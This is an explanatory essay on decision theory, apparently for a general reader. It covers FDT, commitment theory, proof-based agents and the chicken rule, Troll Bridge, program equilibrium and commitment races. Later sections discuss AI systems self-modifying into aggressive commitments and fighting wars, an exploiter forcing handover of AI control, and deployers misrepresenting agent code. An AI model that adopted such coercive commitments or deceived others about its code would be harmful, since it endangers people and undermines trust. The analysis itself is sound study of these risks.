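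Many predictors are possible between one who runs a full simulation and one who checks your passport. MacAskill found it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could reverse what you ought to do. Vaniver replied that most decisions have such a tipping point. For instance, if you always book the cheaper of two hotels, a tiny change in price can reverse your choice.

MacAskill also denied that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators do the same sums if the sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". One commenter answered that the steps of the two processes only need to correspond in the ways that matter to the problem. Demski agreed that supporters of FDT still need to explain which correspondences count, but he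 thought other theories would eventually face similar difficulties.

### Judging acts and dispositions separately

In MacAskill's view, CDT is a standard for judging acts, while FDT looks more like a proposal about which procedure an agent should use. He compared this to chess, where checkmate decides who wins, but players follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. The best procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, it would be a bad theory to follow.

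MacAskill's alternative is *Global CDT*, under which we judge acts, dispositions, rules and everything else separately by their own effects. Under this view, you should take Right, but before the predictor ran her simulation, it would have been good to be disposed to take Left. Lewis had likewise judged the intention to retaliate separately from the act of retaliating. MacAskill did not think this made any one thing both rational and irrational, because an irrational act can come from a disposition it was rational to have.

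Demski replied that a CDT agent would often choose to switch to FDT for later problems, whereas an FDT agent would choose to keep FDT. But MacIntosh's reversion problem arises again once you face the bomb, because Global CDT then recommends losing the disposition to take Left if you can.

### Schmied's theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) tries to keep FDT's advice without claiming that it is rational to burn. Much of the discussion of FDT has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum, and Schmied suggests that its users have really been studying how people should bind their future selves. Decision theory would then cover which choices are rational, and *commitment theory* would cover when to commit oneself to an irrational one.

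Schmied invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to. He calls this tautologically beneficial. Anyone who makes the commitment will refuse most predictors who try to blackmail them and pay the driver who rescues them from the desert, as FDT recommends.

He tests the idea on *Bomb\**, a clearer version of MacAskill's case. The right-hand box now contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the predictor has forecast specifically what you would do on seeing a real bomb in the left-hand box. In a long monologue, a person who has made the great commitment panics, works out what they would have committed themselves to, and reaches for the glitter. They then find that they cannot betray their past self, so they take Left and die.

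Schmied thinks people can commit themselves in this way because they can tell themselves to get up early and then do it, even if they don't feel like it in the morning. But someone who gets up early usually still has a reason to, and is often glad of it later. The example therefore doesn't show whether a decision can bind us when no such reason remains, which is the question in the toxin puzzle. Schmied accepts that only evidence could show whether anyone would keep the commitment when their life was at stake.

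He also believes that commitment theory ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside, such as whether unrealised possibilities exist in some sense. He thinks the forum's usual view is closer to the truth. He adds that anyone who really met such an unlikely bomb should question all their assumptions and wonder whether they had gone mad.

Wei Dai, whose work on updateless decision theory Schmied cites, objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too easily. He would rather look for an account of rationality that we could follow at all times than tell people to force their future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments.

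Other readers doubted that the great commitment is obviously beneficial. One asked whether he had bound himself to demand $9 in every $10 ultimatum game. Another worried about locking in a mistake. Schmied answered that he had left the commitment vague on purpose, so that anyone who found it implied something crazy could decide they had never meant that. The vagueness makes the commitment safer to adopt but also weaker, because the person in front of the bomb has an excellent reason to decide they never meant it to cover this case. Schelling had warned that a target who can see a loophole in a threat has a reason to disbelieve it, and a good predictor would see this loophole.

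Another commenter wrote a different ending to the monologue, in which the person decides that the predictor must have known them better than they knew themselves, takes Right and spends a week picking up glitter with tweezers. The person's inference is sensible, because if you had thought there was even a 1 per cent chance that you would lose your nerve, the bomb's presence should make you almost certain that you will. Under FDT, this is still not a reason to take Right, because you should make whichever choice would be best, regardless of which one you expect to make.

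### Which disagreements are about words

The table compares four positions on Bomb\*. The first three assume that avoiding the death is worth a large sacrifice, but that the death is not bad enough to make Right the better policy.

| Position | Arrange to take Left before the prediction? | Free to choose in front of the bomb | Is taking Left rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global CDT | Yes | Right | No |
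| FDT | Yes | Left | Yes |
| Commitment theory | Yes | Left | Leaves this open |
| No sum can offset any chance of this death | No | Right | No |

FDT and commitment theory disagree mostly about a word, since both agents take Left. They could act differently if, as in Retro Blackmail, the prediction was based on an earlier version of you that had not yet made the great commitment. FDT would still recommend Left. Schmied doubts that anyone has yet predicted people accurately enough for this difference to matter to them.

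MacAskill and supporters of FDT disagree about what to do. MacAskill's agent pays to take Right and lives, while the FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. Calling one choice "rational" and the other "committed" doesn't resolve that disagreement. But both sides can agree about what to arrange before the prediction, so an engineer who programs an agent before anyone predicts its behaviour can often ignore the dispute. It matters for an agent that can still choose but can no longer influence the prediction.

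Someone who would never accept any chance of this death disagrees with the other three about values. Some of Schmied's readers seem to hold this view, since they say they would commit now to staying alive and put up with the glitter. Nothing in FDT shows that they are wrong, although one could ask whether they are equally unwilling to risk death by driving.

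## A rule in a proof-based agent that should never be triggered

In Bomb, the agent dies only because the predictor made a mistake. A program can also contain a commitment that it acts on only if it proves something false, so no outsider's mistake would trigger it. Functional decision theory does not define what would follow if a decision function gave a different answer, and researchers came to this kind of commitment while working on that gap.

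One way to fill the gap is to use formal logic to work out what follows from each action. A *proof-based agent* has its own code and the code of its environment. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, the outcome is worth u", then takes the action with the highest proven value. The proofs use a *formal system*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

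Soares and Fallenstein show how a proof-based agent handles Retro Blackmail. It first looks for a policy that provably leads to its best outcome, in which it loses nothing. It finds such a proof for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too, but finds none for paying. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because any proof about the outcome has to account for them.

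This agent is a definition of good choice, and nobody could run it, because it would have to search forever to be sure that a statement has no proof. Its designers therefore give it an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a proof exists.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. It should prove that taking the $5 is worth 5 and taking the $10 is worth 10, and then take the $10.

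In formal logic, however, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent is not going to take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million" are both true. An agent that proved it would take the $5 could therefore prove that the $10 was worthless. It would then take the $5, making that first conclusion true. Researchers call a claim like "if I take the $10, I get nothing" a *spurious counterfactual*.

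The first proof can really exist, because of *Löb's theorem*. In plain words, if a system can prove that a certain statement is true provided it is provable, then the system can prove the statement outright. We might expect a system to be able to prove this about every statement, as a way of trusting itself, but it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, uses the theorem to derive the bad choice:

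1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then there is also a proof that it does not take the $10, and so a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing.
3. The agent finds that proof, along with a proof that taking the $5 yields 5, and so it takes the $5.
4. This shows that if the agent provably takes the $5, it does take the $5.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent provably takes the $5. If the system proves only truths, that is what happens.

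The third step works only if the agent knows that it would find the proof that the $10 is worthless before any proof that it is worth 10. Knowing this about its own search harms the agent, because without that knowledge it could not complete the argument.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Slepnev published the usual remedy in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. His agent works in three steps:

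1. For each action a, check whether the system proves "the agent does not do a". If it does, do a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a value u such that the system proves "if the agent does a, the outcome is worth u".
3. Do the action with the highest u.

If the second step finds no value for some action, the agent gives up. The first step is the *chicken rule*, which Slepnev's collaborator Vladimir Nesov had worked out earlier that year. Following it is known as playing chicken with the universe. The rule applies even to terrible actions. If the agent could also burn down the building with everyone in it, and proved that it would not, it would have to burn the building down.

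The rule never fires if the system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. If the rule fired for some action, the system would have proved that the agent does not take that action, and the agent would then have taken it. The system would therefore have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

Slepnev first wrote that a triggered rule would make the system *inconsistent*, meaning that it proves some statement and its negation. A reader pointed out that the system only has to be unsound, meaning that it proves something false. A consistent system can be unsound, as Peano arithmetic would be if we added the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. For the first action the agent checks, consistency is enough to keep the rule from firing. For later actions, the proof needs more than consistency, because the system would have to prove that the earlier checks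 had found nothing.

The rule stops the agent from ruling out any action before it has compared them, which prevents the system from proving contradictory claims about an action's value. If the system proved both that taking the $10 is worth 10 and that it is worth nothing, it could also prove that the agent does not take the $10, which would trigger the rule. Since the rule cannot be triggered, the system can prove at most one of the two claims. It can prove that taking the $10 is worth 10, because this follows directly from the environment's code. The agent therefore finds the correct values and takes the $10. It also finds the correct value for burning down the building, and rejects that option in the third step simply because it is worse.

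In the earlier cases, the size of the threatened disaster mattered because the agent might have to carry it out. Here the chance of that is zero if the system is sound and the program runs correctly, so the size doesn't matter. The commitment works by limiting what a sound system can prove about the agent, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

Benson-Tilsen found that an agent can't easily do without something like this rule. He considered agents that have no first step and test possible values for each action in a known order. If such an agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could prove any value for that action, and would record the first one it tested. If it always started with the highest possible value, it would record that value and act on it, which would again make the system unsound. He proved that starting with the highest value for every action is the only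 order that guarantees the best result, and this amounts to playing chicken.

The oracle is less essential. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023), whose author had rediscovered the rule, describes an agent that searches for proofs only up to a certain length. If the shortest proof of an action's value has n steps, the agent also looks for a proof of at most n steps that it will not take the action, and takes the action if it finds one. Any proof that it will not take the action must therefore have more than n steps. The post also includes a joke version for people, who must do anything they conclude they won't do. It advises them to list the acceptable options first, because otherwise anyone who decided that they would never scream in public would have to scream.

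### What the agent must not know

Benson-Tilsen was not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He was also unsure whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. An outsider who trusts the formal system can easily prove that the agent will take the $10 and leave the building alone, but the agent can't, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness.

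A critic argues in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* that contradictions can still arise through things correlated with the agent's choice. For example, an agent might always picture the number it is about to choose, and have brain scans which prove that it will picture a 5. If it took the $10, it would also picture a 10, which contradicts the scans, and from a contradiction any value for taking the $10 follows. The critic says the rule does not prevent this, because the agent has proved nothing about its choice.

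This objection seems mistaken for an agent with an oracle. If the scans prove that the agent will not picture a 10, and taking the $10 requires picturing one, there is already a proof that it won't take the $10. The rule would fire, the agent would take the $10, and the scans would be wrong. The objection may be stronger against an agent with a limited search, which could find the contradictory value without combining those two facts.

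The rule does make it unsafe to give this agent a correct prediction of its own behaviour. Suppose its engineers try to reassure it by adding an axiom that it will never burn down the building. The agent can then prove this in one line, so the rule fires and the agent burns down the building. Its soundness therefore depends on every premise that anyone gives it, including statements about itself that were true before they were added.

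The critic also complains that the rule is a hack, because it blocks one kind of contradiction without explaining how an agent should imagine doing what it won't do. Fallenstein found a case that supports this complaint. One option always leads to a middling outcome. The other leads to the best outcome, unless the system can prove that the agent will not choose it, in which case it leads to the worst. The proof-based agent chooses the first option, even though a program that simply chose the second would get the best outcome.

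To evaluate the second option, the agent in effect considers every situation compatible with its axioms in which it chooses that option. Because it cannot prove that its system is consistent, these include situations in which the system has proved something false. In fact, the agent chooses the second option only in such situations, where the chicken rule (or its equivalent) has fired. In all of them there is a proof that it will not choose the option, so it gets the worst outcome. The agent needed to know what would happen if it chose differently, but it has considered only cases in which it malfunctions.

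### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, illustrates this oddity with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, that means crossing when the agent's formal system is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 if it crosses safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 if it wades through the stream instead.

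Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that uses it could walk across and collect 10, but it never does. The proof for an agent with the chicken rule that checks crossing first uses the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", which is called the *bad news* here.

1. Suppose the system proves the bad news, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Its code allows only two reasons for crossing. Either the chicken rule fired, or the agent found a proof that crossing is worth more than wading.
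3. If the rule fired, the system has proved that the agent does not cross. If the agent found a proof that crossing is worth more, the system has given crossing two different values, and from these it also follows that the agent does not cross.
4. Either way, there is a proof that the agent does not cross. By the chicken rule, such a proof makes the agent cross, and the system can prove this as well. So the system is inconsistent.
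5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. This shows that if the bad news is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves the bad news.

The agent finds this proof, compares −10 for crossing with 0 for wading, and wades through the stream. The chicken rule is never triggered and the troll never blows up anything, but together they leave the agent with 10 less than it would have got by crossing. A rule can change what an agent does without being triggered, because the agent takes the rule into account when it works out what would follow from crossing.

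Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, and to its reasoning as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing it. He did not object to the agent's caution. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

The mistake is harder to excuse in a second version, where the agent uses probabilities and so should be able to take a calculated risk. Under a similar chicken rule, it must take any action to which it gives probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Because of Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, although crossing would then be the better bet unless the agent was more than 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion.

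### Whether the agent is reasoning badly

One reader thought the reasoning sounded sane when put this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I should not cross.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she rejects the winning line. The reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might be right to worry. Demski conceded this for a player who has independent reason to think the move is a sign of a bad day, but he thought it circular to call a move foolish only because a player would have to be a fool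 to make it. By the end of the exchange, he was prepared to believe the proof-based agent was reasoning sensibly, but he still thought the probabilistic agent was completely wrong.

Another reader argued that an onlooker who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, since that step is strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the agent's logic. But the agent shouldn't treat its own choice as evidence in this way, because it is still deciding. Rivals in the chain store game faced a similar question about whether to treat an unexpected price war as evidence about the store, but they were observing another player's choice rather than making their own.

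The reader concluded that the agent should consider only what its action would cause. The agent would then cross the bridge, but it would also pay in Retro Blackmail, like any agent that follows causal decision theory. The agent needs a way to count the link between its choice and that of the researcher's copy while ignoring the link between its choice and the consistency of arithmetic, but logical implication treats both links the same way.

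### Trying the bridge at random

Demski argued that the problem remains even if the agent explores, as many learning programs do, by occasionally taking a random action to see what happens. Exploring might let the agent find out that the bridge is safe, but crossing at random is also crossing for a reason other than that it is a good idea. Exploration adds a third reason for crossing to the agent's code, and if the troll blows up the bridge in that case too, the proof still holds.

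Someone who favours exploration can fairly object that the troll has changed its rule to defeat the remedy. Demski replies that exploration and the chicken rule do the same job. The chicken rule makes the agent take any action it is certain it won't take. A slightly looser rule would make it take any action it considers very unlikely, and exploration replaces that calculation with a random draw. All three keep every action possible so that the agent can evaluate it, but they also make the agent sometimes act for no good reason.

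He also described an agent that learns from experience and gradually discovers mathematical proofs. It might cross the bridge safely for a long time, getting 10 on each trip, until it found the proof based on Löb's theorem and stopped. A program that learns by trial and error and uses no logic can do better, as long as it starts out confident enough to cross.

This argument may not apply to real programs, since Löb's theorem concerns everything a system can prove and a real program finds only finitely many proofs. Demski thought it applies as long as the agent accepts the proofs it sees and eventually sees this one. A comment on *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* mentions a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which makes this more plausible, although the details depend on the program.

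Dropping the chicken rule would remove the trap at the bridge but bring back the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considered much more common. Judging actions by the length of the relevant proofs does not help either, since Eisenstat's example was originally designed to defeat that proposal. Demski left open that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically about itself may be vulnerable to something like it.

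### When the hardware makes mistakes

The proof that the chicken rule is never triggered assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. A stray particle could change a stored "no" to "yes", and the agent would act as if it had proved that it would not burn down the building. The chicken rule would then make it burn the building down, even though its logic was sound.

Suppose each agent makes a thousand decisions a day, each with one disastrous option, and the check on that option gives a false "yes" once in a trillion times. One agent would cause a disaster about once in 2.7 million years, but a million agents would cause one about every 2.7 years. Any program can malfunction disastrously, but this one contains an instruction to carry out the disaster after a single wrong answer. Designers could follow the advice in the joke version and remove disastrous options before the agent starts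 to reason. The agent would then not need the rule for those options, because it would not have to evaluate them.

Hardware errors can also help an agent reason, because they give every action some chance of happening, as trembling hands did in Selten's games. If the troll ignores accidents, an agent that crossed because of a hardware fault would get 10. The proof that crossing always leads to an explosion then fails, and an agent that weighs probabilities should expect the bridge to hold. If the troll counts accidents as a dumb reason, the proof succeeds again.

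But accidents can be misleading evidence about choices. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take an inferior action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. The agent would infer that if it takes the best action, its hardware has been damaged and it will have to pay a large sum to be reset. It might reject the best action for that reason.

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested evaluating actions by imagining that each agent has a small chance of behaving randomly. Slepnev objected that this works only if all the copies make the same error together, since separate errors hide the connection between an agent's choice and its copies' choices. In Counterfactual Blackmail, suppose the agent would normally pay, and the researcher predicts it by running a copy. If the agent refuses by accident, the copy has almost certainly paid, so the virus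 is already out and the agent loses $150 million. Judging by such accidents, the agent would conclude that refusing costs more than the $100 million it would lose by paying, so it would keep paying.

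## Two programs that each commit first

An agent that refuses blackmail is protected only if the blackmailer reads its code and backs off. But the blackmailer could also be a program, written to make its demand regardless of the agent's code. Each program would then succeed only if the other adjusted to it.

The game of Chicken has this structure. Suppose programs A and B drive trucks towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can drive on or give way. The payoffs in this table are invented, and A's is listed first.

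| | B gives way | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| A drives on | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A does best to drive on if B gives way, and to give way if B drives on. They could also toss a coin for the bridge, which would be worth an average of 2 to each and seems fair, since their positions are the same.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the other player's program and then makes the move. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

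DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, gives a classic example by the economist Preston McAfee, a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The program solves the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players submit this program, the texts match and they cooperate. If one player instead submits a program that defects, the other player's program defects too, and the first player ends up worse off than if both had cooperated.

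When the texts match, neither program reaches the instruction to defect, but that instruction still makes cheating unprofitable. Selten asked whether a player would still want to carry out a threat when the time came. Here the player has no decision left to make, because the program makes the move. The other side can read the instruction, so it doesn't have to guess what would happen.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space would make two cooperative programs defect against each other. A program could instead look for a proof that the other will cooperate, or run the other program to see what it does. If each ran the other, neither would ever finish. To avoid this, each program can cooperate outright with some small probability, and otherwise run the other and copy its move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and the others copy it. DiGiovanni points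 out that none of this requires functional decision theory. The text of one program causes the other's move, so an agent that follows causal decision theory can see the benefit of submitting such a program.

All these methods assume that the code on display is the code that will run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who deploy an agent could claim to be running one kind while running another. It suggests cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output as a partial remedy. Even when nobody can understand an agent's code, others may be able to run it many times on different inputs and see how it responds. But the paper says that programs that read each other's code had not yet found practical applications.

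### Many agreements and one crash

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would be happy to settle on mutual cooperation. DiGiovanni contrasts this with bargaining problems, where the players want different agreements. Chicken is a bargaining problem, since each program would like the other to give way. Consider three programs that someone might hand in:

- *Firm* drives on whatever the other code says.
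- *Flexible* gives way only if the other program would not.
- *Coin* tosses a shared coin for the bridge if the other text matches its own, and otherwise drives on.

If Firm meets Flexible, Flexible gives way, so Firm gets 5 and Flexible gets −1. This is an equilibrium, because the owner of Flexible could only have done worse by driving on, and the owner of Firm already has the best possible result. If the owners swap programs, that is also an equilibrium, with the payoffs reversed. Two copies of Coin are an equilibrium too, with a payoff of 2 each, since anyone who hands in something else meets a program that drives on, and can then get no more than −1.

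The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it gave A the bridge nine times in ten, A would average 4.4 and B −0.4. B's owner would still have no reason to hand in a different program, because −0.4 is better than −1. Readable code can therefore make many agreements stable, but it gives the players no way to choose among them.

When two copies of Flexible meet, the rule "yield only if the other would not" is consistent with either one yielding while the other drives on. But two identical programs with no source of randomness and no way to tell themselves apart must do the same thing, so they cannot reach either outcome. If each tries to decide by running the other, they may still be computing when they reach the bridge.

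If Firm meets Firm, they crash. Each program can read the other's code, but neither uses what it reads. This is not an equilibrium, since either owner would rather have handed in Flexible, but the owners may have had to choose before seeing each other's programs. Suppose A's owner thinks B will be Flexible with probability s and Firm otherwise, and suppose two Flexible programs have been given a coin to settle ties. Then the average payoffs for A are:

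Firm: 5s − 100(1 − s)

Flexible: 2s − (1 − s)

Firm is better when s is above 99/102, or about 97 per cent. An owner who is 98 per cent sure that the other side will be Flexible expects 2.9 from Firm and 1.94 from Flexible, so hands in Firm. If both owners are 98 per cent sure, the trucks collide, even though neither owner miscalculated.

### The race to commit

If B's owner will read A's program before writing B, then A's owner should hand in Firm at once. B's owner then has no better reply than a program that gives way. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this advantage could draw AI systems into a race to commit first. He was concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He called them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and give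 in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

Which agent is "first" in this race depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, not necessarily on which committed earlier. An agent that has worked out that its rival is committed has a reason to give way, even if the rival won't exist for another century. Reasoning about a rival can therefore weaken an agent's position as much as observing it. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on agents that avoid updating on logical facts, describes a player who starts to wonder what its opponent will do, realises that it might discover something that would make it back down, and so stops thinking and commits to being aggressive.

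The danger is that agents will commit when they know very little. In Kokotajlo's example, two systems with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, think briefly about game theory. Each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying differently. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

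This could happen if the two systems have to share 100 units of electricity and the second can use at most 50. Maximizing the product of their shares gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead divides the electricity in proportion to the most each could have gained, 100 and 50, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the first system insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands exceed the supply, and each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying that it is committed to punish.

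One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo answered that such an agent also wants to learn more before doing anything drastic, but competition gives it a reason to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well.

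Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replied that people find it hard to make themselves carry out a terrible threat, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Such a system might also be more believable, harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. He recalled a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked what would have happened if she could have bound herself to any threat she liked. He had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything.

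Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. His argument doesn't show how often they would happen, since that depends on how many agents reward those who commit first.

### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks that capable agents would not reward early commitments. In his view, an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. If giving in to those who commit early is a bad policy, the agent won't give in when it learns of such a commitment. Handing in Firm would then lead to a crash instead of a prize, so a sensible rival wouldn't do it. An agent should regret learning something only if another agent punishes it for knowing, and the punisher should lose by doing so.

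Soto agreed that being updateless doesn't mean refusing to learn. But the agent still has to decide in advance which information it will let affect its choice. If it responds to the other side's commitment, it can avoid a crash but may be exploited, and if it ignores the commitment, it can't be exploited in this way but may crash. Which policy looks better depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and Soto saw no rule that would be right for every set of beliefs.

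DiGiovanni objects that the threatener can use Yudkowsky's argument too. The target reasons that if it ignores threats, rivals who read its code won't make any, while the threatener reasons that if it ignores refusals, targets who read its code will give in. If both are updateless and refuse to let the other's demand affect them, they are in the same position as the two owners who have to submit their programs without seeing each other's. Each will be firm if it thinks the other is likely enough to yield, and they may start with incompatible beliefs.

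A peaceful agent might commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. DiGiovanni argues that this prevents conflict only if almost everybody else does the same, or if the others adapt to the agent's policy. The first condition would be likely to hold if all capable agents made decisions in the same way, but two agents can accept the same decision theory and still have different evidence, starting beliefs and reasoning shortcuts. It would be odd for the agent to count on the second, since it has itself refused to adapt to the others.

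Wei Dai raised a related problem by asking what an updateless driver should do when a boulder rolls towards the car. The driver should swerve, because boulders don't respond to policies. But then an agent that wants the driver to swerve has a reason to make itself as much like a boulder as possible. A defender of Yudkowsky's view can answer that the driver should swerve for natural boulders, but not when somebody has set a boulder rolling, or turned themselves into one, to make drivers swerve. This is a good policy if the driver can tell the difference, but an agent using this tactic would try to hide where the boulder came from.

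More intelligence may not solve this problem. Soto compared it to playing the board game Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. He thought the ability to cooperate might grow faster, but that this needed an argument.

In a later discussion, Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic. He argued that committing to a ruthless demand is worthwhile only if most of the others will give in, and that it will lead to many fights if many of them have learned or evolved defences against exploitation. He added that kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. Wei Dai was less reassured, because AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better than people at dealing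 with threats, and a future exploiter could demand far more than money. For example, it could require its victim to build an AI system loyal to the exploiter and hand over control.

DiGiovanni also expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more of the agents they might meet would accept fair demands. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether we can rely on agents to avoid such conflict than about whether they usually will. In the bridge example, a crash is so much worse than giving way that even a small proportion of firm programs matters.

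### Giving way most of the time

An agent can discourage threats without refusing all of them. In the ultimatum game, it could accept unfair offers just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, and it can do the same in Chicken. Suppose B is Firm and A gives way with probability q. B then gets an average of 5q − 100(1 − q), when it could have had 2 by agreeing to toss a coin. The threat is unprofitable if q is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If A gives way 97 per cent of the time, B gets

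0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is slightly less than the fair deal.

A would lose nothing by adopting this policy if every potential threatener read A's code and chose the coin toss instead. But if B is already committed, A's average payoff is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × (−100) = −3.97, compared with −1 if it always gives way. The policy is therefore worth having only if it deters enough threateners. The last column of the table shows how many are enough, assuming that all of them would threaten an agent that always gives way and that those deterred agree to the coin toss.

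| How often A gives way to Firm | B's average payoff | A's average payoff | Share of threateners A must deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | −1 | |
| 97 per cent of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 | About 50 per cent |
| Never | −100 | −100 | About 97 per cent |

Giving way 97 per cent of the time is much safer than always refusing, and it is just as effective against a threatener that cares only about its average payoff. Against one that ignores incentives, it achieves nothing and causes a crash about once in 33 meetings. Over a hundred such meetings, the chance of at least one crash is about 95 per cent. If the crash stands for a war that could happen only once, an agent that expects to meet many such threateners would do better to give way every time.

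The method also leaves A badly off against an opponent with little to lose. Suppose B would lose only 5 in a crash instead of 100. A then has to give way less than 70 per cent of the time, and its average payoff against a committed B falls to about −31. To choose the right probability, A has to know how much B would lose in a crash. If A believes the figure is 100 when it is 50, giving way 97 per cent of the time leaves B with 3.35, so B gains from the threat. A threatener facing this policy would therefore want to seem to have a great deal to lose, whereas threateners usually benefit from seeming reckless.

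A refusal also has to be final. In an ultimatum game over $10, an agent might accept $1 with probability just under 5/9, so that a proposer who demands the other $9 averages slightly less than the $5 from an even split. But if the proposer can offer an even split after a refusal, it gets $9 a little over half the time and $5 otherwise, for an average of about $7.20. The agent can prevent this by refusing to hear second offers, but then it will miss some good deals with people who have honestly changed their minds.

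Honest disagreements about fairness can also make negotiations fail. In the electricity example, the second system treats 50 units each as fair, and the first asks for 67. To make that request unprofitable, the second has to reject it at least a quarter of the time, and those negotiations fail even though neither system is trying to exploit the other.

An older proposal of Yudkowsky's tries to avoid such failures. Each side begins with the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives that are worse for both, until the other side accepts one. Neither side gains by asking for more than is fair, and they probably settle without a fight. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Friendly offers this procedure to a hostile AI called Clippy. Clippy declines because it expects Friendly to back down without the procedure, and fears that Friendly would ask for more if a fight were ruled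 out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but to check that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have asked for if Clippy had declined, which is another choice nobody can observe once Clippy agrees to take part.

### Commitments that come back

The *boomerang* protocol instead gives agents time to withdraw conflicting commitments. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain (a record kept jointly by many computers) or a powerful international body. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before then, its maker must submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and the decision is opened after the deadline. The decision may depend on what happens to an earlier commitment, but not normally on what happens to a later one.

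Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a delay of one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to driving straight. Bob hasn't noticed, and makes the same commitment a second later. In ordinary Chicken they would crash, but the delay gives them both time to see the conflict and that Alice committed first. Bob can submit a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob's is cancelled and he swerves.

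The delay also gives Alice and Bob time to find a better agreement. In the original example, driving on while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20 because it ruins the car's paint. Bob can propose that they both stop, that he publicly admit Alice is the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20. Another rule lets Alice make her withdrawal depend on Bob's later commitment to this plan, so she doesn't have to trust him.

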